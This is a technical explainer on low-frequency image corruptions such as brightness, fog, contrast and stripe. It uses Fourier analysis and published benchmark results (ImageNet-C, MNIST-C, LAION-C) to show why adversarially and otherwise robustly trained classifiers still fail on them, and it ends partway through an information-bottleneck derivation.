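# Low-frequency image corruptions and why robust training leaves them unsolved

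## What makes a corruption low-frequency

An image corruption is a change to a picture, such as sensor noise, blur, fog or a shift in brightness, that no attacker has chosen and that leaves the correct label the same for a human viewer. A corruption is low-frequency when the change varies slowly across the picture, as when every pixel brightens by the same amount. It is high-frequency when the change differs from one pixel to the next, like the grain in a photograph taken in the dark. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found that training on noisy images, or on images with small changes chosen to fool the model, made image classifiers more accurate under high-frequency corruptions but less accurate under low-frequency ones such as fog and contrast loss.

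An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which pass the pixels through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's output, and the final layer computes a score for every label. The intermediate numbers are the network's learned representation of the image. Training adjusts the weights that produce them until the predicted labels match the correct ones on a large set of examples. This procedure doesn't account for pictures unlike the examples. If every training digit is white on pure black, a representation that relies on the black background causes no errors during training, and the errors appear only when someone turns up the brightness.

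### The benchmarks and their scores

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) set the pattern for measuring how much accuracy classifiers lose on corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and named the result ImageNet-C. The types include several kinds of noise and blur, as well as snow, frost, fog, brightness and contrast. The test measures average performance over corruptions that do not depend on the classifier, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst small change an attacker could tailor to a particular model. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions because the benchmark is meant to measure performance on corruptions that are new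 to the model.

They also released an edition for CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. In their survey *Larger is not Better*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) count 19 corruption types in the CIFAR editions, while Yin and colleagues worked with 15 in CIFAR-10-C.

MNIST-C is the counterpart for handwritten digits. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the underlying MNIST images as 28×28 pixels, with a white digit on a black background. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) started with 31 corruptions and kept 15 that broke models in different ways. For each, they chose one severity at which models failed but the digit stayed legible, and they checked legibility by eye. Brightness and fog are modified from ImageNet-C, but the stripe corruption, which inverts the pixel values in a vertical band down the middle of the image, is not. Contrast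 is among the 16 corruptions left out of the main benchmark.

Researchers still use MNIST-C. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025), for example, evaluates on all 15 of its corruption types. However, *RECAP* (2026) uses the name "MNIST-C" for a different collection of 75 test sets, which follows the ImageNet-C definitions at five severities and has no stripe corruption.

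The simplest score is accuracy, the share of images that a model labels correctly; the error rate is the remainder. Mean corruption error, or mCE, compares a model f with a baseline model f₀. With E(f) for the error rate of f on corruption k at severity s, and K corruptions in all,

mCE = (1/K) · Σₖ [ Σₛ E(f) / Σₛ E(f₀) ]

A value below 1 (or below 100 in the many papers that multiply by 100) means fewer errors than the baseline, which differs between papers. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, while Yin and colleagues divide on CIFAR-10-C by those of their own conventionally trained network, so the two papers' mCE figures can't be compared directly. A relative version first subtracts each model's error on clean images, so it measures only the error that the corruption adds.

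When a model fails on only a few corruptions, its accuracy on each corruption is safer evidence than mean accuracy or relative mCE. Mean accuracy can understate the failure. On a benchmark of 15 corruptions, a model that loses 60 points of accuracy under brightness and nothing elsewhere loses only 4 points on average. Relative mCE can overstate it. If the baseline loses 2 points under brightness and another model loses 50, brightness enters the average as a ratio of 25.

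### An image as a sum of waves

Any row of 28 pixel intensities is the sum of a constant and waves that rise and fall once, twice, and so on up to 14 times across the row. The 14-cycle wave alternates between light and dark at every pixel, which is the finest pattern a row of this length can hold. The discrete Fourier transform calculates how much the constant and each wave contribute to the row.

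In two dimensions the building blocks are ripples that cover the whole picture, with u cycles from left to right and v cycles from top to bottom. A ripple with v = 0 is a set of soft vertical bars; if neither number is zero, the bars slant. For an image X whose pixel in column m and row n has the value X(m, n), between 0 for black and 1 for white, the transform is

F(u, v) = Σₘ Σₙ X(m, n) · e^(−2πi(um + vn)/28)

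The exponential is shorthand for a cosine and a sine wave with the given number of cycles. The sum is large when the light and dark parts of the picture line up with that wave. Each F(u, v) is a complex number whose size, |F(u, v)|, is the strength of the wave and whose angle sets where its crests lie. At u = v = 0 the wave is flat, so F(0, 0), the zero-frequency component, is the sum of all 784 pixel values. Dividing it by 784 gives the average intensity. The other components come in pairs of equal strength, at (u, v) and (−u, −v), so the frequencies below are written with a plus-or-minus sign.

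The energy of a picture is the sum of its squared pixel values. By Parseval's theorem, it also equals the sum of |F(u, v)|² over all frequencies, divided by 784, so we can calculate what share of the energy lies at each frequency. The square root of the energy is the L2 norm, the usual measure of how large a change to an image is.

Photographs have most of their Fourier amplitude at low frequencies, because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface or region, such as a wall or a stretch of sky. Yin and colleagues found this pattern when they averaged |F(u, v)| over the CIFAR-10 validation images.

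### The spectrum of the difference

To classify a corruption, they subtracted the clean image from the corrupted one, pixel by pixel, and applied the Fourier transform to the difference, C(X) − X. They then averaged the strength at each frequency over the validation images at severity 3. Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount to every pixel, was spread evenly over all frequencies. The differences for fog and contrast had most of their energy at frequencies near zero.

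Many blurs are high-frequency corruptions, even though a blurred photograph looks smooth, because the difference between the original and the blurred image consists of the fine detail that the blur removed. Shifting a digit sideways is not a low-frequency change either, even if it affects much of the picture. A shift of d pixels on a black background leaves the average intensity unchanged, and the difference at horizontal frequency u is the digit's own component times 2·sin(πud/28), a factor close to zero for small shifts at the lowest frequencies.

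Yin and colleagues reduced the spectrum to one number, the fraction

‖H(C(X) − X)‖² / ‖C(X) − X‖²

where the double bars denote the L2 norm and H is a high-pass filter, an operation that deletes slow variation and keeps fast variation. They averaged this fraction over all validation images and all five severities. Their filter keeps a square of 27 by 27 components centred on the highest frequency and sets the rest to zero. On a 32×32 image, that definition keeps a component only if it has at least three cycles in both directions. Pure noise spreads its energy evenly over 1,024 components, of which the filter keeps 729, so it scores about 71%. A perfectly uniform brightening scores zero.

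No threshold on this scale separates low from high. Yin and colleagues use the terms only relatively, because natural images are so concentrated at low frequencies that noise, which is spread evenly across frequencies, is high-frequency by comparison. The fraction also doesn't depend on the size of the corruption. It is the same for a brightening too faint to see and one that washes out the picture, so the norm must be considered separately.

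### Two corruptions worked by hand

Adding b to every pixel of an entirely black 28×28 image, the background of every MNIST digit, produces a difference with energy 784b² and L2 norm 28b, or 14 for b = 0.5. Every wave except the flat one sums to zero over the image, so F(0, 0) = 784b and every other component is zero, which means the change is entirely at zero frequency.

Independent noise with standard deviation b has the same expected energy, 784b², if no pixel is clipped at black or white, so noise and brightening can be equally large and have opposite spectra. The benchmarks do not hold size constant. For small images, the software package YAMLE's adaptation of the original ImageNet-C routines uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 at severity 1 and 0.10 at severity 5, and brightness steps of 0.05 and 0.30. On a grey picture with no saturated pixels, the two changes are nearly equal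 in norm at severity 1, but brightness is three times as large at severity 5. If a model does worse under severe brightness than under severe noise, the cause may be frequency, size, or both.

Now invert a vertical band w pixels wide. On black, the difference is 1 inside the band and 0 outside it, with energy 28w and norm √(28w). Nothing varies from top to bottom, so all the energy lies on the horizontal frequency axis, where v = 0. The share at frequency u is

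[sin(πuw/28) / sin(πu/28)]² / (28w)

which becomes w/28 at u = 0. For a band 8 pixels wide the norm is almost exactly 15, close to that of a brightness shift of 0.5, and the energy falls as follows.

| Horizontal frequency u | Share of the energy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28.6% |
| ±1 | 43.5% |
| ±2 | 17.1% |
| ±3 | 1.5% |
| ±4 | 0.9% |
| ±5 and above | 8.3% |

About 89% of the change's energy is at two cycles or fewer across the picture. The rest comes from the band's two sharp edges, which a few slow waves cannot reproduce. These shares depend heavily on the band's width. A 14-pixel band has half its energy at zero frequency and 91% within two cycles, while a 2-pixel band has only 35% within two cycles and is barely low-frequency. Mu and Gilmer describe the stripe and the brightening without giving a width or a step, so the 8 pixels and the 0.5 used here are illustrative, not the benchmark's settings.

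The high-pass fraction fails on this example because its filter deletes every component with two cycles or fewer in either direction, and a vertical band has zero cycles from top to bottom. The score is therefore zero for a vertical band of any width, even one pixel. The distribution along the axis describes stripes better.

### Corruptions that depend on the image

Both calculations are more complicated for real digits and photographs, because the amount a pixel changes depends on the original image. The table gives the definitions for a grey image. Brightness, contrast and fog follow the code in YAMLE, and the stripe follows Mu and Gilmer's description. MNIST-C may use different constants for brightness and fog.

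| Corruption | New pixel value | Difference C(X) − X |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, step b | X + b, with a ceiling at 1 | b or 1 − X, whichever is smaller |
| Stripe | 1 − X inside the band, X outside | 1 − 2X inside the band, 0 outside |
| Contrast, factor c, image mean μ | μ + c(X − μ) | −(1 − c)(X − μ) |
| Fog, strength a, cloud P | (X + aP) / (1 + a) | (P − X) · a/(1 + a) |

(The fog row assumes that the brightest pixel in the clean image is pure white. The cloud P takes values from 0 to 1.)

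**Brightness.** A pixel that is already white cannot get brighter, so brightening is clipped at white. Suppose a digit consists of 100 white pixels and b is 0.5. The 684 black background pixels rise to mid-grey and the digit's pixels stay white, so the difference between the two images is 0.5 on the background and 0 on the digit. Clipping reduces the norm of this difference from 14 to 13.1, and its zero-frequency share from 100% to 87%, which is the background's share of the picture. The corruption is still mostly low-frequency, but it is no longer a uniform shift. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* defines an image's brightness as its mean pixel value and its contrast as the gap between its largest and smallest values. By that definition, the brightened digit has half the contrast of the original. On a picture with only black and white pixels, clipped brightening is a loss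 of contrast combined with an upward shift, and a drop in accuracy could come from either.

Colour also makes the change non-uniform. The ImageNet-C routine converts each pixel to hue, saturation and value, where value is the largest of the red, green and blue intensities, and adds the step only to the value. With a step of 0.3, a dark red pixel (0.5, 0, 0) becomes (0.8, 0, 0), while a black pixel becomes grey (0.3, 0.3, 0.3).

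**Stripe.** Inverting the band turns black pixels white and white pixels black, so strokes inside it change by −1 and the background changes by +1. The norm is √(28w) for any black-and-white digit, but the spectrum depends on the strokes. If 50 of the 224 pixels in an 8-pixel-wide band are white, the zero-frequency share is 9%, compared with 29% if they are all black. Only (1 − 2·50/224)², or 31%, of the energy has the shape of a plain band, and the other 69% follows the strokes. The strokes are a few pixels wide, so part of this energy is at higher frequencies. The digit also becomes black on white in the middle of the image while staying white on black at the sides. A model might fail because of the broad band, its two edges or the reversed strokes, so the stripe is a less pure test of low-frequency robustness than brightness.

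**Contrast.** The difference between the corrupted and original images is a faded negative of the original with its mean removed. It has no zero-frequency component, and at every other frequency its strength is 1 − c times the original's, where c is the contrast factor. Contrast loss is low-frequency on photographs because photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. Brightness and contrast are both classed as low-frequency, although the brightness difference is almost all zero-frequency energy and the contrast difference has none. Comparing them therefore tests whether average intensity alone explains classifier failures. If it does, classifiers should have trouble with brightness changes but not with contrast loss.

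**Fog.** The routine builds its cloud with the diamond-square algorithm, which starts from a coarse grid, sets each midpoint to the average of its neighbours plus a random displacement, then halves the grid spacing and repeats with smaller displacements. In YAMLE's settings for small images, the range of the displacements shrinks by a factor of nine at each halving at severity 1, but only by a factor of about three at severity 5, so the most severe fog is rougher as well as thicker. The rescaling afterwards dims the original picture, giving it a weight of 1/(1 + a) in the result. This weight falls from 83% at severity 1 to 40% at severity 5; at severity 4, where a = 1, the foggy image is the average of the picture and the cloud. Fog therefore adds slow variation and lowers contrast, and on a dark picture it also raises the average intensity.

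The average spectrum records how strong each ripple typically is. It omits the angles, which determine where the crests lie, and any way the change depends on the image. Two corruptions with the same average spectrum may therefore pose different problems for a classifier. For example, Yin and colleagues constructed "fog noise", random additive noise with the same typical strength as fog at every frequency. Unlike fog, it does not dim the underlying picture, and its crests fall at random.

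### Spatial frequency and spectral bias

Spectral bias, a term that goes back to Rahaman and colleagues (2019), is the tendency of neural networks to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. Frequency in that term means how fast the network's output changes as its input changes, whereas spatial frequency is how fast intensity changes from place to place within one input.

A preference for slowly varying functions does not by itself make a network prefer the slowly varying parts of an image, because how quickly a function changes with its input can be unrelated to the spatial frequencies it responds to. For example, a function that multiplies an image by a checkerboard of +1s and −1s, pixel by pixel, and adds up the result is linear in its input. It varies as slowly as any non-constant function can, but responds only to the highest spatial frequency an image can contain.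 The sine of 1,000 times the average intensity oscillates rapidly as the image brightens, but depends only on the zero-frequency component.

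## How hard these corruptions are, by dataset and model

Classifiers with standard training usually keep most of their accuracy under low-frequency corruptions. On photographs, brightening lowers their accuracy only a little. Fog and contrast loss lower it more, though often less than noise or blur. On handwritten digits, the same kind of brightening barely affects some models but lowers the accuracy of others to chance. Several models designed to be robust are among the worst affected, and a model that fails on one low-frequency corruption can do well on another.

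### Six models on MNIST-C

Mu and Gilmer tested six digit classifiers on their benchmark. One is a plain convolutional network, which scans the image with small learned filters and was trained only on clean digits. Three more are convolutional networks with adversarial training, which uses small input changes chosen to raise the model's loss. The table below labels these three by the source of the changes and a letter for the architecture. PGD stands for projected gradient descent, a search that builds up a harmful change in small steps. GAN stands for generative adversarial network, in which a second neural network learns to produce the changes.

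The other two models are a capsule network and ABS ("analysis by synthesis"). The capsule network represents the parts of a digit with small groups of neurons. ABS learns a separate model of how each digit looks and chooses the digit whose model best fits the image.

The table gives accuracy in percent. Low-frequency corruptions come first, and the others follow in order of the plain network's accuracy.

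| Test set | Plain | PGD-A | PGD-B | GAN-B | Capsule | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2 | 98.4 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 99.4 | 99.0 |
| **Brightness** | 97.3 | 44.6 | 10.4 | 31.0 | 19.7 | 98.1 |
| **Fog** | 91.7 | 65.2 | 50.1 | 62.3 | 16.3 | 52.1 |
| **Stripe** | 91.5 | 62.5 | 80.2 | 76.3 | 30.3 | 24.4 |
| Shot noise | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98.2 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 97.3 |
| Dotted line | 98.1 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 91.6 | 95.7 | 98.5 |
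| Spatter | 97.8 | 96.0 | 95.6 | 96.0 | 98.1 | 95.2 |
| Shear | 97.7 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 97.4 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Scale | 96.0 | 85.9 | 91.9 | 92.3 | 96.3 | 86.2 |
| Impulse noise | 95.2 | 57.5 | 55.7 | 50.3 | 85.5 | 97.1 |
| Glass blur | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.2 | 94.7 | 93.5 | 90.6 |
| Rotate | 93.7 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.5 | 93.5 | 91.7 |
| Motion blur | 93.7 | 93.5 | 92.4 | 93.0 | 90.6 | 82.5 |
| Zigzag | 91.8 | 70.1 | 76.0 | 82.1 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
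| Canny edges | 67.2 | 79.8 | 80.5 | 82.6 | 78.5 | 62.8 |
| Translate | 56.3 | 53.8 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 63.7 | 50.2 |

Brightness lowers the plain network's accuracy by 2 points, and fog and stripe lower it by about 8 each. Translate, which shifts the digit, and Canny edges, which replaces the strokes with their outlines, lower it much more. Those two account for 58% of the accuracy the plain network loses across the 15 corruptions, while brightness, fog and stripe together account for 13%. If all 15 were equally hard, any three would account for 20%, so this network is not especially weak against low-frequency corruptions. In the other five models, brightness, fog and stripe together account for between 42% and 67% of the loss.

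PGD-B scores 10.4% on brightness, about the same as guessing randomly among ten digits. Mu and Gilmer mention a possible reason, that the model learned a threshold at mid-grey, which works only while pixels stay close to black or white. The table can't show how much of the damage comes from adversarial training itself, because it has no ordinarily trained network with architecture A or B. PGD-B and GAN-B share an architecture but differ by 21 points on brightness, so the source of the adversarial changes seems to matter as well.

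The three adversarially trained networks also fail on impulse noise, a high-frequency corruption that turns scattered pixels black or white. They score between 50% and 58% on it, while the plain network scores 95% and ABS 97%. On shot noise, which is milder, all six models score above 97%. The plain network already handles both kinds of noise well, so adversarial training has little room to improve on noise in MNIST-C. Yin and colleagues found a different pattern on photographs, where robust training brought large gains on noise and losses on fog.

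The order of difficulty in the table depends partly on the severity that Mu and Gilmer chose for each corruption. A larger brightness step would have moved brightness down the list. Comparing models on the same corruption is more reliable than comparing corruptions, because all the models in a given row of the table were tested on the same images.

The plain network's published mean accuracy of 91.2% includes the clean test set as a sixteenth condition. The mean over the 15 corruptions alone is 90.7%. The capsule network's published mean of 77.6% obscures its low accuracy on the three low-frequency corruptions, where it scores 30% or less. It scores at least 63% on everything else.

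### Brightness and stripe come apart

ABS scores 98.1% on brightness and 24.4% on stripe, while PGD-B scores 10.4% on brightness and 80.2% on stripe. A single quantity called "low-frequency robustness" can't explain these scores, because the model with more of it would do better on both corruptions.

There is no sign of such a quantity in the other models either. The three adversarially trained networks rank in reverse order on stripe compared with brightness. Across all six models, the rank correlation between the two corruptions is −0.26, where +1 would mean an identical order and −1 a reversed one. Six models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but a strong positive one would probably have shown up.

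ABS may tolerate a shift in overall intensity but remain vulnerable to slow variation across the picture. It loses less than 1 point on brightness, which raises the whole black background by the same amount, but 47 points on fog and 75 on stripe, which both change some parts of the background more than others. In Fourier terms, it would handle a change at zero frequency and fail on changes at one or two cycles. This is a guess from three numbers, and stripe also reverses the strokes inside the band. ABS models how each digit looks, so it could fail on stripe for that reason alone.

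PGD-B's scores could instead reflect a sensitivity to how much of the background changes. It fails when the entire background brightens, gets about half the digits right under fog, and does best when the change covers only a band in the middle. The two explanations would call for different remedies, so a method that fixes brightness may not help with stripe.

The double dissociation shows that the two failures can occur separately, but they could still share a cause in some models. The capsule network, for example, fails on brightness, fog and stripe, and its scores are consistent with a common cause.

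Stripe results also vary a great deal between copies of the same network. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Faller and Martin, 2026) trains a network of about 12,000 parameters on clean MNIST with five different random seeds and tests each copy on Mu and Gilmer's benchmark. It measures performance by the Brier score, which sums the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. A perfect classifier scores 0, and one that gives every digit a probability of 10% scores 0.9.

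| Corruption | Mean Brier score | Standard error over five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Fog | 0.120 | 0.008 |
| Stripe | 0.415 | 0.124 |
| Translate | 0.432 | 0.018 |
| Canny edges | 0.633 | 0.038 |

As with Mu and Gilmer's plain network, brightness is among the easiest corruptions, and stripe is the third hardest after Canny edges and translate. But the standard error for stripe is more than three times as large as for any other corruption. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.28 between seeds, so some copies of the network probably handled stripe fairly well while others failed on much of the test set. Training on clean digits evidently does little to determine how a network responds to an inverted band.

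This weakens any conclusion from a single stripe score. The plain network's 91.5% and PGD-B's 80.2% might each have been noticeably lower with another seed. The double dissociation is less likely to depend on the seed, because the gaps are 56 points on stripe and 88 points on brightness, but confirming it would require repeated training runs of ABS and PGD-B.

### Ordinary models on photographs

Yin and colleagues report the accuracy of two conventionally trained residual networks on corruptions from CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, averaged over the five severities of each corruption. Residual networks are convolutional networks in which shortcut connections carry information past some of the layers. For ImageNet, Yin and colleagues tested 12 of the 15 corruptions and applied them to images in memory instead of using the published files, which are also compressed.

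| Accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 76.2 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 69.8 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 57.2 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 44.5 |
| Average over all corruptions tested | 77.3 | 50.9 |
| Hardest corruption | 54.3 (impulse noise) | 36.6 (zoom blur) |

Brightness is the easiest corruption on both datasets, lowering accuracy by about 1 point on CIFAR-10 and 6 on ImageNet. Fog and contrast are the most harmful low-frequency corruptions on photographs. Fog lowers accuracy by 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 19 on ImageNet, and contrast lowers it by 14 and 32.

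Contrast loss, which leaves average intensity unchanged, harms these two networks far more than brightening does, so a shift in average intensity is not what harms them most. The benchmark doesn't match the two corruptions in size, however, so contrast may be harder partly because its steps are bigger.

Low-frequency corruptions aren't the hardest for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-10, brightness and fog are the two easiest of the 15 corruptions, and contrast is the sixth easiest. Impulse noise, glass blur, shot noise and speckle noise all reduce accuracy to about 70% or less. On ImageNet, contrast is the fifth hardest of the 12 corruptions. Zoom blur, glass blur, impulse noise and shot noise are harder, while fog is above the average. Fog and contrast stand out for their response to robust training.

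Faller and Martin tested a smaller residual network on CIFAR-10 with seven corruptions, and brightness was again the mildest. The network's Brier score was 0.149 under brightness, compared with 0.126 on clean images and 0.616 under impulse noise. They didn't test fog or contrast.

Some of these failures begin suddenly, which an average over five severities doesn't show. Yin and colleagues report the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on fog as 96.1%, 94.8%, 94.0%, 90.7% and 74.3% from severity 1 to severity 5. About 70% of the accuracy lost to fog is lost between severities 4 and 5. If their fog also grows rougher with severity, as YAMLE's does, the most severe fog differs from the mildest in kind as well as in amount.

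### ImageNet-C corruptions on digits

The name MNIST-C is also used for sets that apply the ImageNet-C corruptions to digits. Brightness scores on such a set are not comparable with scores on Mu and Gilmer's MNIST-C. A paper that lists defocus blur or JPEG compression among its MNIST-C corruptions is using such a set, even if it cites Mu and Gilmer.

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *LaF*, used such a set to test a method for ranking models without labelled data. They collected 30 MNIST models and 30 CIFAR-10 models from GitHub. The MNIST models had about 7,000 to 3.3 million parameters and scored 85.3% to 99.5% on clean digits. For every corruption and severity, they report the lowest and highest accuracy among the 30 models.

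| Corruption | Digits, severity 1 | Digits, severity 5 | CIFAR-10, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 66.2–99.5 | 9.1–97.1 | 60.6–92.6 |
| Fog | 9.7–97.1 | 9.7–73.4 | 32.2–75.6 |
| Contrast | 37.5–99.2 | 8.0–92.1 | 15.5–64.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 84.9–99.5 | 16.9–96.0 | 25.1–71.1 |
| Shot noise | 84.9–99.5 | 83.1–98.7 | 31.8–72.0 |
| Defocus blur | 58.6–95.7 | 2.0–18.3 | 32.0–86.1 |

Under the most severe brightening, the accuracy of the 30 digit classifiers ranges from 9.1%, which is no better than guessing, to 97.1%. Since the best classifier recognises almost every digit, the brightened images still contain the necessary information, and the low scores are due to the models. On fog, the weakest result is no better than guessing even at severity 1.

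Under the low-frequency corruptions, digit models differ widely in accuracy even at severity 1. The weakest model on contrast scores 37.5% and the weakest on fog 9.7%, while the weakest on either kind of noise still scores about 85%, close to the lowest clean score in the collection. Gaussian noise produces an equally wide range only at high severities. However, the extremes don't show how the models in between perform, and a single bad model can set the minimum on several rows.

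On CIFAR-10, the same type of corruption has a much smaller effect. The clean scores of the 30 CIFAR-10 models range from 69.9% to 95.9%, and the most severe brightening lowers the bottom of that range by 9 points and the top by 3. At severity 5, brightness has both the highest minimum score and the highest maximum score of all 15 corruptions. A plausible reason for the difference between the datasets is that CIFAR-10 photographs vary in exposure and background, so the training images cover many average intensities, while MNIST training images all have a pure black background. However, the two collections also contain different models.

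Contrast corruption is mild for the best CIFAR-10 models until severity 5. The highest accuracy falls from 95.8% at severity 1 to 87.4% at severity 4, then to 64.8% at severity 5, where only impulse noise has a lower maximum. Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern for fog, where one severe level accounts for most of the loss in accuracy.

The best of 30 models scores 18.3% on digits with defocus blur, so the blur may have made the digits unreadable for people too. If so, it would not count as a corruption in the strict sense.

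*RECAP*, a 2026 paper on training without backpropagation, also reports scores for individual corruptions on a set of this kind. Its method sends the digit through a fixed random recurrent network, sorts each unit's average activity into one of eight levels, and records which pairs of units share a level. It then compares these pairs with a stored template for each digit. The scores are relative corruption errors, which give the error each corruption adds as a percentage of the error it adds for AlexNet.

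| Relative corruption error | Shot noise | Brightness | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Fully connected network | 10 | 100 | 98 | 78 |
| ResNet-18 | 77 | 100 | 108 | 116 |
| Same random network, linear readout | 14 | 99 | 93 | 77 |
| RECAP | 5 | 52 | 70 | 46 |

A small fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every pixel, makes only a tenth of AlexNet's added errors on shot noise but does no better than AlexNet on brightness. Replacing the linear readout with RECAP's templates nearly halves the added errors on brightness, but they are still much higher relative to AlexNet's than the added errors on noise. None of these models was trained on corrupted digits.

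RECAP's advantage is smaller in practice than in these figures because they exclude errors on clean digits, where RECAP's error rate is 11.7% and ResNet-18's is 0.9%. A score of 100 also doesn't show absolute performance, since a model would get that score whether it and AlexNet both lost 5 points or both fell to chance accuracy.

### Large pretrained models and people

Models trained on images from the web have made ImageNet-C a weaker test. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 58 vision models, from small convolutional networks to large transformers, with ImageNet reduced to 16 broad categories such as bird, boat and chair. Average accuracy on the corresponding version of ImageNet-C stayed near or above 60%, and the large models lost little accuracy as corruption severity increased.

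High scores on ImageNet-C don't establish that these models can handle corruptions absent from their training data. Li and colleagues searched LAION, a large collection of web images used for training, and easily found pictures resembling the benchmark's noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. They also measured the Fréchet Inception distance, which is how far apart two sets of images are in a network's feature space. It was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C, and about 70 between LAION and their new benchmark, LAION-C.

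LAION-C consists of six artificial distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web, each at five intensities. The closest to a low-frequency corruption is Luminance Checkerboard, which divides the picture into a grid and changes the luminance of the cells in alternation. If the grid is eight cells across and the change is equally strong everywhere, about two thirds of its energy lies at four cycles in each direction, and most of the rest comes from the sharp edges between cells. Four cycles is low for a photograph 224 pixels wide, which can hold up to 112. Unlike a uniform brightening, a balanced checkerboard leaves the average intensity unchanged.

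The Vertical Lines distortion rebuilds the picture from bent vertical line segments, which preserves the colours but destroys contours. It has little in common with the MNIST-C stripe, which leaves every contour in place.

Li and colleagues give detailed scores for a large vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. It was first trained to match about two billion web images with their captions, then trained on ImageNet labels.

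| LAION-C distortion | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 |
| Glitched (shifted segments and colour channels) | 69.8 |
| Geometric Shapes (overlaid figures) | 64.4 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 |
| Mosaic (tiles replaced by small pictures) | 45.2 |
| Stickers (overlaid image patches) | 24.6 |

The luminance distortion is by far the easiest of the six. If the 88.2% is a plain average over the five intensities, the model must score at least 41% at the strongest, even if it made no mistakes at the other four. Guessing among 16 categories would give about 6%. This is evidence that large pretrained models aren't generally weak to broad luminance changes, although it comes from one model and one pattern, and doesn't cover fog or loss of contrast.

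Li and colleagues also tested two multimodal models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which take both text and images as input, and found LAION-C challenging for them. Both models date from 2024, so their results may not apply to the multimodal models in use in 2026.

For the human comparison, 19 students with normal or corrected vision classified LAION-C images in a dark laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Together they completed 11,400 trials. On Luminance Checkerboard, Geometric Shapes and Stickers, the best model was far more accurate than the best participant. On Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, the two had similar accuracy, though people outperformed every model on the strongest level of Vertical Lines.

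This result reverses the usual assumption that people tolerate changes in lighting and machines don't, at least for the best models and this distortion. It doesn't extend to the digit benchmarks. Mu and Gilmer write that their networks fall well short of human performance on MNIST-C, but they didn't measure human accuracy, so we don't know whether people would score 99% or 95% on the striped digits.

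The strongest LAION-C images may also stretch the definition of a corruption. Li and colleagues chose the highest intensity of each distortion so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer could only guess. Where people could only guess, they could not recover the image's label in the time allowed, and a model that still answered correctly was using information they had missed.

Agreement between people and models on individual images was limited. Li and colleagues measured it by error consistency, which is 1 when two observers make mistakes on exactly the same images and 0 when their mistakes overlap only as much as chance predicts. Values between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, within the range earlier studies found for older, less accurate networks. Li and colleagues suggest that the best models rely on cues that people don't, probably including the background.

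## An information-bottleneck objective that leaves brightness and stripe unsolved

One of Mu and Gilmer's networks may fail on brightness because it learned a threshold at mid-grey through adversarial training, but digit classifiers trained without it can fail just as badly. *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck* (Jeong, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an objective meant to make a network robust without assuming which corruptions will occur. On MNIST-C, it greatly reduces errors on noise and blur but doesn't reduce them on brightness, fog or stripe. Jeong and colleagues name brightness and stripe as low-frequency corruptions that remain hard.

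The argument starts from shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but fail when conditions change. In a clean MNIST image, a digit pixel can be recognized either because it isn't black or because it is lighter than the background around it. The two cues agree on every training image. After brightening, no pixel is black, so a network that learned only the first cue can't separate the digit from the background, even though the second cue still works.

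### Two codes for one image

The mutual information I(a; b) is the amount by which knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b. It is zero when the two are independent. With ten equally common digits, the uncertainty about the label y is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. If the digit can always be determined from a representation z, then I(z; y) is also about 3.32 bits.

The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 1999, looks for a representation z of the image x that maximizes

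I(z; y) − β · I(x; z)

The first term rewards information in z about the label. The second applies a penalty of β for every bit of information z contains about the image, which favours a compact representation.

Compression is a problem when an image contains several cues for the same label. Once z holds one reliable cue, a second adds nothing to I(z; y) but still increases the penalty by β per bit. The best solution therefore keeps only one cue, and the objective does not favour the one that will survive a change of lighting.

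Jeong and colleagues first imagine an adversary that corrupts the image to x̂. The corruption must preserve all the information about the label, so that I(x̂; y) = I(x; y), but it removes as much label information as possible from the representation z. If the encoder (the part of the network that computes z) ignored any cue to the label, the adversary could keep that cue and delete all the others, so the encoder can withstand this adversary only by keeping every cue. Searching over all such corruptions is infeasible because they range over every possible image and the constraint is hard to compute.

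As a substitute, the encoder produces a second code, z_n, for the nuisance, meaning the information in an image that doesn't bear on its label. In a digit, this includes slant and stroke thickness. The nuisance-extended objective is

I(z; y) − β · I(x; z) − I(z_n; y) + α · I(x; z, z_n)

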